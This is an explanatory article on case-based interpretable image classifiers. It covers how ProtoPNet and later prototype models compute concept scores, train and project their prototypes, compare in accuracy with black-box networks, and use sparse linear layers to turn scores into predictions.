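# Checking the concepts and following the prediction in case-based image classifiers

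## The two steps and what a person is asked to do at each

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a species of bird or a grade of arthritis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through labelled examples. Such a network can be very accurate even when people have no idea why it put a picture in a given class. Researchers in interpretable machine learning look for models whose calculations people can follow. One of their main designs for images has two steps. In the feature extraction step, a neural network turns the image into scores for a set of concepts, which are things a person could recognise, such as a striped wing. In the prediction step, a short calculation, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a class.

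Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, walk through one such classification, using a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They had trained their model, ProtoPNet, on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that researchers use to test most models of this type. ProtoPNet's neural network reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 locations and gives each location a list of between 128 and 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each location corresponds to a region of the photograph, called a patch. The numbers serve as the patch's coordinates in a latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. The closer two patches are in this space, the more alike the model counts them.

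ProtoPNet also stores points in the latent space called prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a training photograph. One prototype for the red-bellied woodpecker shows a head and another shows a wing. The model measures the distance between each prototype and every location in the new photograph, then converts the distances into similarity scores, with smaller distances giving higher scores. Each prototype's scores form a grid called an activation map, which can be enlarged, coloured and laid over the photograph as a heat map to show a person where the match is. The model uses only the highest score in each grid. In this case, the bird's head scored 6.499 against the head prototype, and its wing scored 4.392 against the wing prototype.

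The model multiplies each of these concept scores by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the class's logit, its score before conversion into a probability. If both weights were one, the head and the wing would together add 10.891 to the woodpecker's logit. The model computes a logit for each of the other 199 species in the same way and predicts the species with the highest logit, which here is the correct one.

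### Why a person might accept a first step that nobody can follow

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind the split in a short passage of *Interpretable Machine Learning*. With a table of data, where each column (age, number of past strokes) means something by itself, the whole model can be a short sum. This doesn't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and using only a few pixels would not make a model easier to understand. So Rudin and colleagues separate feature extraction from prediction and set a different requirement for each. They concede that a person may not be able to understand the full mapping from image to concepts, but the person may still be able to "visually verify" that the network has found a particular concept in the picture. The model then combines the concepts, usually in a sparse linear combination (a weighted sum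 in which most weights are zero), or in some other calculation that a person can understand.

In symbols the model is a chain *x* → *c* → *y*, where *x* is the image, *c* the list of concept scores and *y* the class. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two arrows as functions, *c* = *g*(*x*) and *y* = *f*(*c*). For a linear prediction step with *m* concepts, the logit of class *k* is

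*w*<sub>*k*1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>*k*2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*km*</sub>*c*<sub>*m*</sub>

with one weight *w* for each pairing of a class and a concept. The title of their paper is also the name of a related family: a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Prototype models and concept bottleneck models differ in where the concepts come from. The chain is the same, and it is still in use: *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes the same two steps and places the main design problem in the reliable prediction of concepts.

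For *g*, the person compares its output with the image. They can look at the photograph and see whether there is a woodpecker's head in the marked place without knowing how the network arrived at a high score for "woodpecker head". In much the same way, one can check a claimed square root by squaring it, although squaring gives an exact answer and looking at a picture does not. For *f*, the person has a stricter task. They go through the calculation itself, reading off the scores, multiplying them by the weights, adding the results, and comparing the totals of the classes in question.

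Rudin and colleagues say only that the person "may" be able to verify the concept. Elsewhere in the survey, they distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. A model whose first step is a deep network is partially interpretable. Rudin and colleagues also say that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. In their example, a doctor finds that a model for reading mammograms has learned a prototype of text, perhaps a patient ID left on some of the training images. The doctor then has good reason to discount the model's score.

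### Reasoning from cases

ProtoPNet is a form of case-based reasoning, an older approach that solves new problems using known solutions to similar past ones. A birdwatcher reasons this way when she compares a bird with the species she already knows. Rudin and colleagues divide the computer versions into two types.

A nearest-neighbour method keeps all the training examples. To classify a new image, it finds the *k* closest examples and takes the majority label among them. The simplest version needs no training, but every new image requires many distance computations, and the neighbours it finds may be unrepresentative of their class. Prototype methods avoid both problems by learning a small set of typical cases and comparing new images only with those. Learning vector quantization, one of the earliest, matches each training example to its nearest prototype. It then moves the prototype a little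 towards the example if the two belong to the same class, and away from it otherwise.

Both types need a good measure of distance. Comparing raw pixels works badly for images, since two photographs of one bird in different poses have few pixel values in common. Newer methods therefore use a neural network to map each image to a point in latent space and measure straight-line distances there. Rudin and colleagues note that this is mathematically equivalent to learning a new distance measure for the original images. This is a drawback for the person doing the checking, because similarity is now measured in a way the network has learned.

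Both types originally compared whole observations with each other. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which resembles a plain cheesecake in its base and a strawberry pancake in its sauce but matches neither recipe well as a whole. A building can likewise combine elements of several styles. Comparing parts with parts solves this problem. It also suits the visual check, because "this head looks like that head" points to a definite place in the photograph, while "this bird looks like that bird" leaves the person to guess which features the model used.

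### A network that drew its own prototypes

The first network to build prototypes into deep learning still compared whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) started from an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a short code and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that code. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The model stored 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers. Because prototypes had the same form as codes, the decoder could turn them into pictures.

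Training balanced four aims. The model had to classify correctly, and the decoder had to rebuild images faithfully. Every prototype had to lie close to some training image in latent space, so that its decoded picture would look like a real digit, and every training image had to lie close to some prototype, so that the prototypes would spread out and cover the data. When Li and colleagues removed the last two aims in a second experiment, on computer-rendered cars seen from eleven angles, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

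For one handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three whose pictures looked like sixes, and the model gave the class 6 a probability of 99.99%. This network summed distances instead of similarities, so its weights have the opposite sign from ProtoPNet's. Each of the three sixes had a weight of about −11 for the class 6, so the farther an image was from them, the more its total for 6 fell. Accuracy on the test digits was 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

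One of the fifteen prototypes shows why a person needs the weights as well as the pictures. It looked like a 2 when decoded, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) were larger in magnitude than its weight for 2 (−2.69). Someone who saw only the picture would have taken it as evidence about 2s, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as shared among the three digits and note that it would look like a 7 without its tail.

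Digits on a blank background are easy to draw, but Chen and colleagues, a team that included Li, reported in 2018 that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes after training on natural images. Later decoder models had similar problems. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) reports that prototypes decoded from a set of small photographs were generally too blurry to help a person judge what the model had learned about a class, and attributes this partly to the images' low resolution. *ProtoVAE* (2022) also reports blurred prototypes, and interprets the blur as a sign that each prototype stands for the average of a group of images. Even if that interpretation is right, a person who can't make out the picture of a concept can't use it to decide by eye whether a particular bird has that feature.

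Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder and made each prototype identical to the latent representation of a training patch, so that it could be displayed as a piece of a real photograph. This became the usual practice. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on models that compare parts, describes training patches as the way to display a prototype.

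### Explanations inside and outside the computation

Li and colleagues contrast their design with post-hoc explanation, the more common practice of training a network for accuracy alone and fitting an explanation to it afterwards. They object that one can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, none of which is the actual reason for it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this problem is unavoidable. If a separate explanation agreed with the original model in every respect, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and its reader does not know which.

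Her example from image classification is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that matter most to the network's output. She shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A person can learn from them which part of the image matters to the network's output, but not what the network does with it.

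A prototype model makes its prediction by adding up similarity scores multiplied by weights. The explanation of the prediction step is faithful because the person follows this same sum, rather than the output of a second model that could be wrong. The feature extraction step is more complicated because the person checks the scores by looking at pictures that the model doesn't use to compute its prediction. Software draws the heat map from the scores and cuts the prototype's patch out of a training photograph. Li's decoder was also not used when the network classified a new digit. The pictures therefore have to be a good guide to the scores.

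### What has to be true for the argument to work

Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on how training turned out.

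Together with the passage from Rudin and colleagues, this gives four conditions. The display must show the evidence that affected the score. The network must detect the concept in the same images as the person does. The score must carry no other information that the prediction uses. The combination of scores must be short enough to follow.

When the heat map highlights the woodpecker's head, the person assumes that the head produced the score of 6.499. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) turns this assumption into a requirement that the area outside the highlighted region should not influence the result. If someone blacked out the branch, the sky and the rest of the bird, the score for the head should stay nearly the same.

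*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact condition for agreement between person and network: two patches look similar to a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. The condition fails if the model gives a high score to a patch in which a person sees no woodpecker's head, or a low score to one in which the head is plain to see. ProtoPNet attaches no words to its prototypes, so the person also has to guess which concept each one represents. If the stored patch shows a red crown, the concept could be the colour, the shape or the texture.

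A score can also pass both of these tests and still mislead. Suppose the score for "striped wing" is high for every striped wing and low for every plain one, but slightly higher when there is water in the background. The person correctly confirms the stripes, while the prediction step uses the difference caused by the water. This is leakage, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as undesired information passing through the bottleneck. It can happen when the scores are real numbers instead of yes or no, because small differences in a score can carry extra information.

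The demand for a short combination goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which sets a stricter standard than the two-step argument. Under that standard, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. No one could do that with the network that produces the concept scores. Rudin and colleagues in effect ask for simulatability only from *c* to *y* and rely on the visual check for the rest. What counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and someone who wants to know why the model chose one species over another has to keep track of two sums.

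## How a prototype network finds parts that resemble training examples

The scores in those two sums come from distances in latent space. Whether a short distance means that two things look alike depends on how the model computes distances and what its designers rewarded during training. ProtoPNet remains the reference design for both, and most newer models are easiest to describe by how they differ from it.

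### From a photograph to a similarity score

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters across an image. The first filters respond to simple local patterns such as edges. Later layers filter those responses again, so each location in a later grid reflects a wider area of the photograph. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), with filters already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then added two small layers that process each grid location separately, the last of which converts every number to a value between 0 and 1.

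Each cell of the resulting 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph. However, the numbers in a cell can depend on much more of the photograph than that square. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that existing prototype networks actually localise to the entire image.

Chen and colleagues gave every species ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the whole of CUB. Each prototype is a list as long as the list for one patch. To get the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, the model subtracts one list from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. It does this for all 2,000 prototypes and all 49 patches, 98,000 times per photograph. It then turns each squared distance *d*² into a similarity score *s*:

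*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype coincide. The score is about 0.7 when *d*² is 1, about 2.4 when it is 0.1 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Close to the prototype, each tenfold cut in squared distance adds about 2.3 to the score, so very good matches score clearly higher than good ones. Far from the prototype, the score is near zero and hardly changes with distance.

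The example in Chen and colleagues' diagram of the model can be worked backwards. A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head, and 1.447 against a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore ε, the formula can be rearranged to

*d*² = 1 / (*e*<sup>*s*</sup> − 1)

For the clay-colored prototype, *e*<sup>3.954</sup> is about 52.1, so the squared distance is 1/51.1, or about 0.02. For the Brewer's prototype, *e*<sup>1.447</sup> is about 4.25, so the squared distance is 1/3.25, or about 0.31. Taking square roots gives distances of 0.14 and 0.55, so the photograph's best match for the Brewer's prototype was about four times as far away as its best match for the clay-colored one. Both distances are small for this space, which has at least 128 coordinates that each run from 0 to 1, so two points can have a squared distance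 of 128 or more. By the model's measure, the bird's head is very similar to a clay-colored sparrow's and fairly similar to a Brewer's.

The model uses only the highest of a prototype's 49 scores, which Chen and colleagues interpret as how strongly the part is present in *some* patch of the image. Taking the maximum discards where the part is and how many times it appears, so a wing gets the same score anywhere in the grid, and a second wing doesn't raise it. It also makes the concept score depend on one patch. Hoffmann and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression can drastically lower a patch's similarity to the prototype, even when the patch looks much the same to a person.

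### What the training loss rewards

Before training, the prototypes are arbitrary points and a short distance to one of them means nothing. Chen and colleagues adjust the network and the prototypes together by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure takes a small batch of training images, works out how to change each adjustable number so as to lower a total called the loss, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. ProtoPNet's loss is

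cross entropy + λ<sub>1</sub> × cluster cost + λ<sub>2</sub> × separation cost

where the researchers choose λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to set how much the two costs count.

Cross entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. For one image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the model gives the right species a probability of 90%, the cross entropy is about 0.1, and if it gives 10%, the cross entropy is 2.3. This is the only one of the three terms that measures the predictions themselves.

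The cluster cost measures how far training images are from the prototypes of their own species. For each image, it takes the smallest squared distance between any of the 49 patches and any of the species' ten prototypes, then averages these distances over the training set. When this average is low, nearly every woodpecker photograph has at least one patch close to a woodpecker prototype.

The separation cost is the same calculation over the 1,990 prototypes of all the other species, with a minus sign in front, so the loss falls as the nearest of those prototypes gets farther away. Chen and colleagues introduced this term, which earlier work on prototype learning had not explored.

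During this stage, training holds the weights of the final sum fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species, so it can lower the loss only by rearranging the latent space. If a patch of a sparrow photograph moves close to a warbler prototype, the model subtracts half of that prototype's score from the sparrow's logit, and the cross entropy rises.

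The negative weights and the separation cost both favour prototypes that belong to only one species. A striped wing shared by a dozen species makes a poor ProtoPNet prototype, because it would score highly on photographs of all of them. The prototypes the network keeps are closer to "the striped wing of a golden-winged warbler", so the model's concepts are narrower than the general terms a person might use for them.

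The loss does not require the ten prototypes of a species to differ from one another. The cluster cost depends only on the closest pair of patch and prototype, so the other nine prototypes can settle anywhere that helps the classification, including on the same part. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads. They reasonably take this as a sign that neighbouring prototypes share a meaning, but it also shows that the sum for one species can count much the same evidence several times. Some prototypes represent background instead of part of the bird. Chen and colleagues report that the training patches nearest to these prototypes usually come from a mixture of species, and that a program can use this to remove them.

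The loss also does not measure whether two patches look alike to a person. People supply a species name for each photograph and, for the cropped version of CUB, a rectangle around the bird, but they do not mark heads or wings. Training places two patches close together because this helps to tell species apart. Birds of one species have similar heads, so a person will often see the likeness too, but training would work equally well with a likeness that people cannot see.

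### Moving each prototype onto a real patch

After joint training, a prototype may not exactly match any patch of any photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore add a step they call projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from all the training images of the same species. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 patches in each, the search covers roughly 1,500 patches per prototype.

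Projection changes every distance to the prototype, so it could also change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. It concerns an image that the model classified correctly before projection, and it uses a number δ between 0 and 1 to express how far the prototypes may move. It has four assumptions:

- The patch nearest to each prototype is the same one before and after projection.
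- No prototype moves more than a small fraction of its distance to that patch. With δ at one half, the limit is about 22% for prototypes of the correct species and a little under 18% for the others. The patches nearest to the correct species' prototypes must also lie close to them already, at a squared distance of at most 1 − δ.
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, *m*′.
- The weights in the final sum are 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others.

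Projection can then lower the logit of the correct species by at most

Δ = *m*′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raise the logit of any other species by at most the same amount. If the correct species was ahead of the runner-up by at least 2Δ, it stays ahead.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) equals 2 when δ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 2.25 halfway between. Since δ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the product is always more than 2. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead, 2Δ, is therefore always more than 20 log 2, which is about 13.9, and can be as much as 16.2. The correct species has to lead by an average of about 1.4 points per prototype. The two sparrow heads differ by 2.5 points, so a lead of this size is possible on one prototype, but the leads on all ten would have to average about that much.

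The ratio of two classes' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, and *e*<sup>20 log 2</sup> is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The guarantee therefore covers only images for which the model considers the correct species at least a million times as probable as the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe these as examples that the model predicted correctly with some confidence, which understates the requirement. Images are most likely to fail this requirement when the top two species are similar, such as two sparrows.

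An image that fails the condition may still keep its prediction, because the bound is loose. As δ approaches 0, so does the distance that prototypes may move, and prototypes that don't move can't change any logit, yet the theorem still requires a lead of 13.9. The theorem also sets the weights between a prototype and other species to 0, whereas the model sets them to −0.5 in the first round of training. The accuracy of finished models on new photographs is better evidence that projection does little harm. Neither the theorem nor the accuracy shows whether the chosen patch accurately represents what the prototype responds to.

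### In what sense the two steps are separate

Chen and colleagues compare their design with bag-of-visual-words models, an older family that also compared image patches with a stored set of typical ones. In those models, a fixed, hand-designed procedure called SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) turned each patch into a list of numbers. Researchers used those lists to build the set of typical patches, called "visual words". They then trained the classifier separately, so it had no influence on which patches counted as similar.

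The classification loss strongly shapes the features and prototypes in ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues fit the final weights separately only at the end of training. After projection, they freeze the network and the prototypes and refit the weights of the final sum, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and other species towards zero. This is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They report that the refit raises accuracy further. They can also repeat the cycle of joint training, projection and refitting.

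So the two steps are separate when the finished model classifies a photograph, since the image affects the logits only through the concept scores. But the network that produces those scores was trained to make the woodpecker total high for woodpeckers. Any difference between patches that helps with this can affect the distance, whether or not it belongs to the woodpecker's head. A person who confirms the head in the visual check that Rudin and colleagues propose may therefore mistake the score for an independent observation that the sum then uses.

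The training cycle is still in use. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues including Rudin, keeps the original ProtoPNet but replaces straight-line distance with the angle between the two lists of numbers. The paper reports that ProtoPNet had been hard to train because results depended heavily on settings such as λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, and that using the angle makes it much less sensitive to them. The supplement, Moffett (2026), still lists phases of projection, refitting and joint training, along with coefficients for the cluster and separation costs.

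Other models also vary the measure of similarity. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these measures. TesNet also uses the angle. ProtoPool subtracts the average score in the grid from the highest, so a slight match everywhere adds nothing to the result. Another group of models treats each prototype as a bell-shaped cloud with its own width instead of a single point, so the same distance lowers the similarity less when the cloud is wide.

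### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with an ordinary classifier that used the same convolutional network and was trained on the same cropped photographs from CUB. The results below are from the 2019 conference version of their paper.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
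| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary classifiers, and it was higher on the two VGG networks, where the ordinary classifiers were weakest. On photographs of 196 car models, the accuracies differed by at most 3 points.

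Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8% by adding the logits of three ProtoPNets built on different networks. The combined model is still a weighted sum of similarities, so they argue that it keeps its interpretable form. However, each species now has 30 prototypes, which gives a person three times as many terms to check and add. Cropping also helped. On full photographs, the three networks used there scored 72.7% to 75.7% individually and 80.8% together. The one black-box model in their comparison, B-CNN, reached 84.1%. The highest figure, 86.5%, came from MA-CNN, which highlights the parts of the image that matter but does not compare them with stored examples.

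### Two designs from 2026

Schlinge (2025), which introduced a software library for evaluating prototype models, still described building truly interpretable models with accuracy comparable to black boxes as an unresolved challenge. By changing how prototypes are formed, two designs from 2026 come close to meeting that challenge on CUB, or meet it according to their own figures. *ProtoQuant* learns the prototypes without changing the network, while *OPAL* fixes the prototypes and trains the network.

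*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained classifier and freezes its feature layers. It then learns a codebook, which is a list of typical patch vectors, without class labels. Training assigns each patch to the code closest to it in direction and moves each code towards its patches. A second stage replaces the classifier's last layer with a newly trained one that adds up code scores with weights of zero or more. At every location the code scores add up to one, so one code can score higher only if others score lower. The model keeps each code's highest score over the image.

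This brings back some of the separation in the old bag-of-visual-words models, since the class labels play no part in choosing the codes. The labels did shape the frozen features, though, because those come from a classifier. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are projected onto training patches, a code ends up near the average of the patches it moves towards. Janusz and colleagues describe no projection step that would make it equal to one of them, but they still count the codes as grounded in the training data, and illustrate each code with the training patches nearest to it.

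Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, object to the complexity of ProtoPNet's training, in which the network has to match prototypes that are also changing. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) had already moved away from learnable prototypes. *OPAL* sets its prototypes before training and never changes them. Each of the 200 species gets five prototypes, and each of the 1,000 prototypes is one axis of a 1,000-dimensional latent space. Because the axes are at right angles, no two prototypes can move closer together.

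For every location in the grid, the network produces 1,000 prototype scores that add up to one, so a patch that scores highly on one prototype must score low on the rest. The model takes the highest score for each prototype over all locations and rescales this list to length one. It then measures the distance from the list to an anchor point for each species, which has equal values for that species' five prototypes and zeros elsewhere, and predicts the species with the nearest anchor. Because all these lists have length one, this is equivalent to adding up each species' five scores with equal weights and choosing the species with the largest sum.

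*OPAL* trains in one stage, with cross entropy as its only loss and no clustering, separation or projection. The competition between prototypes reduces the repetition seen in ProtoPNet's jay and cardinal. Carretero and colleagues measured how often the prototypes of a species had their highest scores at the same location, on a scale from 0 (all at different locations) to 100 (all at one). On CUB the average was 77.3 without the competition and 1.7 with it. A species' five prototypes can still score highest on the same part at different locations, since a large wing can cover several cells. An axis is also not a piece of any photograph, so a person can learn what it stands for only by looking at patches that score highly on it.

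### How far the accuracy gap has closed

The table compares the accuracy of both models on CUB with that of an ordinary classifier built on the same network. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network from 2022, and DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, in which every patch can exchange information with every other.

| Model | Underlying network | Prototype model | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
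| *ProtoQuant* | ResNet-50 | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| *ProtoQuant* | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| *ProtoQuant* | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| *OPAL* | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| *OPAL* | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |

Carretero and colleagues conclude that *OPAL* outperforms its black-box counterparts. Across nine networks and five datasets, it matched or beat the ordinary classifier in 39 of 45 comparisons, and its average advantage over all 45 was 2.94 points. The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because the ordinary classifiers scored lower in this study than in others. With the same ResNet-50, the ordinary classifier reached 84.5% in Janusz and colleagues' comparison but only 72.6% in Carretero and colleagues'. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reached 88.4% and 84.2% respectively. Carretero and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-152 reached 76.0% on cropped birds, whereas Chen and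 colleagues had obtained 81.5% from a ResNet-152 on such images in 2019. Carretero and colleagues used one training recipe for all networks, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the recipe seems to have suited the ordinary classifiers badly. *OPAL* beats a black box trained in the same way but has not beaten a well-trained one, and its 85.6% is below both of the ConvNeXt-Tiny figures for *ProtoQuant*.

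Comparisons between prototype models have the same problem. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% on CUB, 5 points below the ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier. But Chen and colleagues published that figure for ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, a much older network, so the underlying network probably explains at least part of the gap. When Soria and colleagues trained several designs themselves in 2026, ProtoPNet reached 83.9% on CUB, ahead of PIP-Net (82.7%), a later model with a sparser final sum, but behind TesNet (86.8%).

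ImageNet is a harder test, with a thousand classes that range from flowers to household objects. With ResNet-50, *ProtoQuant* reached 77.9% against 80.9% for the ordinary classifier, and with the larger ConvNeXt-Large it reached 82.9% against 84.1%. *OPAL* reached 76.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, against 76.7%. Across the 2026 results, prototype networks lose between zero and about 3 points of accuracy compared with strong black boxes. That is little better than ProtoPNet's worst case on birds in 2019, but it now holds for stronger networks and far more varied images.

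Accuracy also depends on how many concepts the model uses. *ProtoQuant* scored 87.8% on CUB with its full codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the largest weights for each species, the number that ProtoPNet started with, accuracy fell to 67.2%. They infer that a frozen network spreads the information that distinguishes species over many codes. Fine-tuning after the cut brought the ten-code version back to 86.1%, so a sum over a few codes can be nearly as accurate as a sum over many, provided that the model is trained for it.

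## How a sparse linear layer turns concept scores into a prediction

Chen and colleagues printed part of the sum for the red-bellied woodpecker whose head scored 6.499 and whose wing scored 4.392. They call it a scoring sheet, and each row shows the points one prototype adds to the species' logit. The sheet has three rows each for the correct species and a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker, but both totals also include rows they left out.

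| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third row | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, first row | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second row | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third row | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
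| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

The red-bellied woodpecker leads its rival by 15.850 points, so the model assigns it more than seven million times the probability. The printed rows account for 9.967 points of that lead. If every weight were exactly 1, the lead on those rows would still be 8.259, so in this case following the sum mostly means comparing similarity scores.

The sheet also shows how much the prediction depends on each match. If a person looks at the heat map and decides that the marked patch isn't a woodpecker's head, she can cross out the first row. That leaves the red-bellied woodpecker with 25.067 points, which is still the highest score. If she crosses out all three printed rows, it has 15.807 points left and the red-cockaded woodpecker scores higher.

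### The other 1,990 prototypes

The sheet looks short because it shows only a species' own prototypes. ProtoPNet's last layer has 400,000 weights, one for each pairing of its 2,000 prototypes with the 200 species. Only 2,000 of these weights connect a prototype to its own species. The other 398,000 connect prototypes to other species and start at −0.5.

A little algebra shows what those negative weights do at first. Let *S*<sub>*k*</sub> be the sum of the ten similarity scores for species *k*, and *T* the sum of all 2,000 scores. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the logit of species *k* is

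*S*<sub>*k*</sub> − 0.5(*T* − *S*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 1.5*S*<sub>*k*</sub> − 0.5*T*

*T* is the same for every species, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the difference between species *k* and species *j* is 1.5(*S*<sub>*k*</sub> − *S*<sub>*j*</sub>). The 398,000 negative weights make every lead 50% larger but never change the order, so a person could ignore them and still identify the predicted species.

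This stops being true once the weights differ from one another, which can happen when training refits the last layer. A prototype of a Brewer's sparrow could then count heavily against one species and hardly at all against another. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by adding to the loss a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the 398,000 weights between prototypes and species other than their own. Weights between prototypes and their own species are not penalized, so the woodpecker's could rise from 1 to 1.1 or more.

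They want the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it does not belong to another". They don't argue for this at length, but there are good reasons for it. Ruling out one species leaves 199 others. Presence is also easier to check by eye than absence. A person can check that a photograph contains a woodpecker's head by looking at one marked patch, but to check that it contains nothing like a Brewer's sparrow's head, she has to look over the whole bird, and the heat map shows her only the closest match, however poor.

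The refit pushes these weights close to zero, but not necessarily to zero, and many small weights can add up. If 1,990 weights were each −0.002 and the average similarity score were 1, they would lower the logit by about 4, almost as much as the woodpecker's wing raises it. Soria and colleagues describe the last layer of traditional ProtoPNets as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class. Comparing two species takes 20 multiplications if a person ignores the small weights, and 4,000 if she wants the exact logits.

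### How a penalty makes a weight exactly zero

Statisticians call the sum of absolute values an L1 penalty. It can set weights to exactly zero, which the more familiar penalty on squared weights cannot. The elastic net combines the two. In the version for predicting a number, it chooses the weights that minimise half the average squared error plus λ times

α(|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>*m*</sub>|) + ½(1 − α)(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>²)

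Here λ sets how strong the penalty is, and α sets the mixture, from only squares at 0 to only absolute values at 1. Classifiers use cross entropy instead of squared error, but the penalty works the same way.

The effect is easiest to see when the concept scores are uncorrelated and all have the same spread (a variance of one), because each weight then has its own solution. If *b* is the weight that fits the data best without any penalty, the size of the penalised weight is

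(|*b*| − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

and it keeps the sign of *b*. If |*b*| is no larger than λα, the weight is zero. The table applies this to four invented concepts for a woodpecker, with λ at 0.5.

| Concept | No penalty | Squares only (α = 0) | Elastic net (α = 0.5) | L1 only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| Barred wing | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Pale breast | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
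| Branch | −0.2 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty divides every weight by 1.5, so small weights shrink but stay nonzero. L1 subtracts 0.5 from the size of each weight and sets any smaller than that to zero. The squared penalty keeps small weights because removing them barely lowers it. For example, the square of 0.01 is only 0.0001. L1 uses the absolute value, which falls at the same rate all the way to zero, so a concept keeps its weight only if that weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

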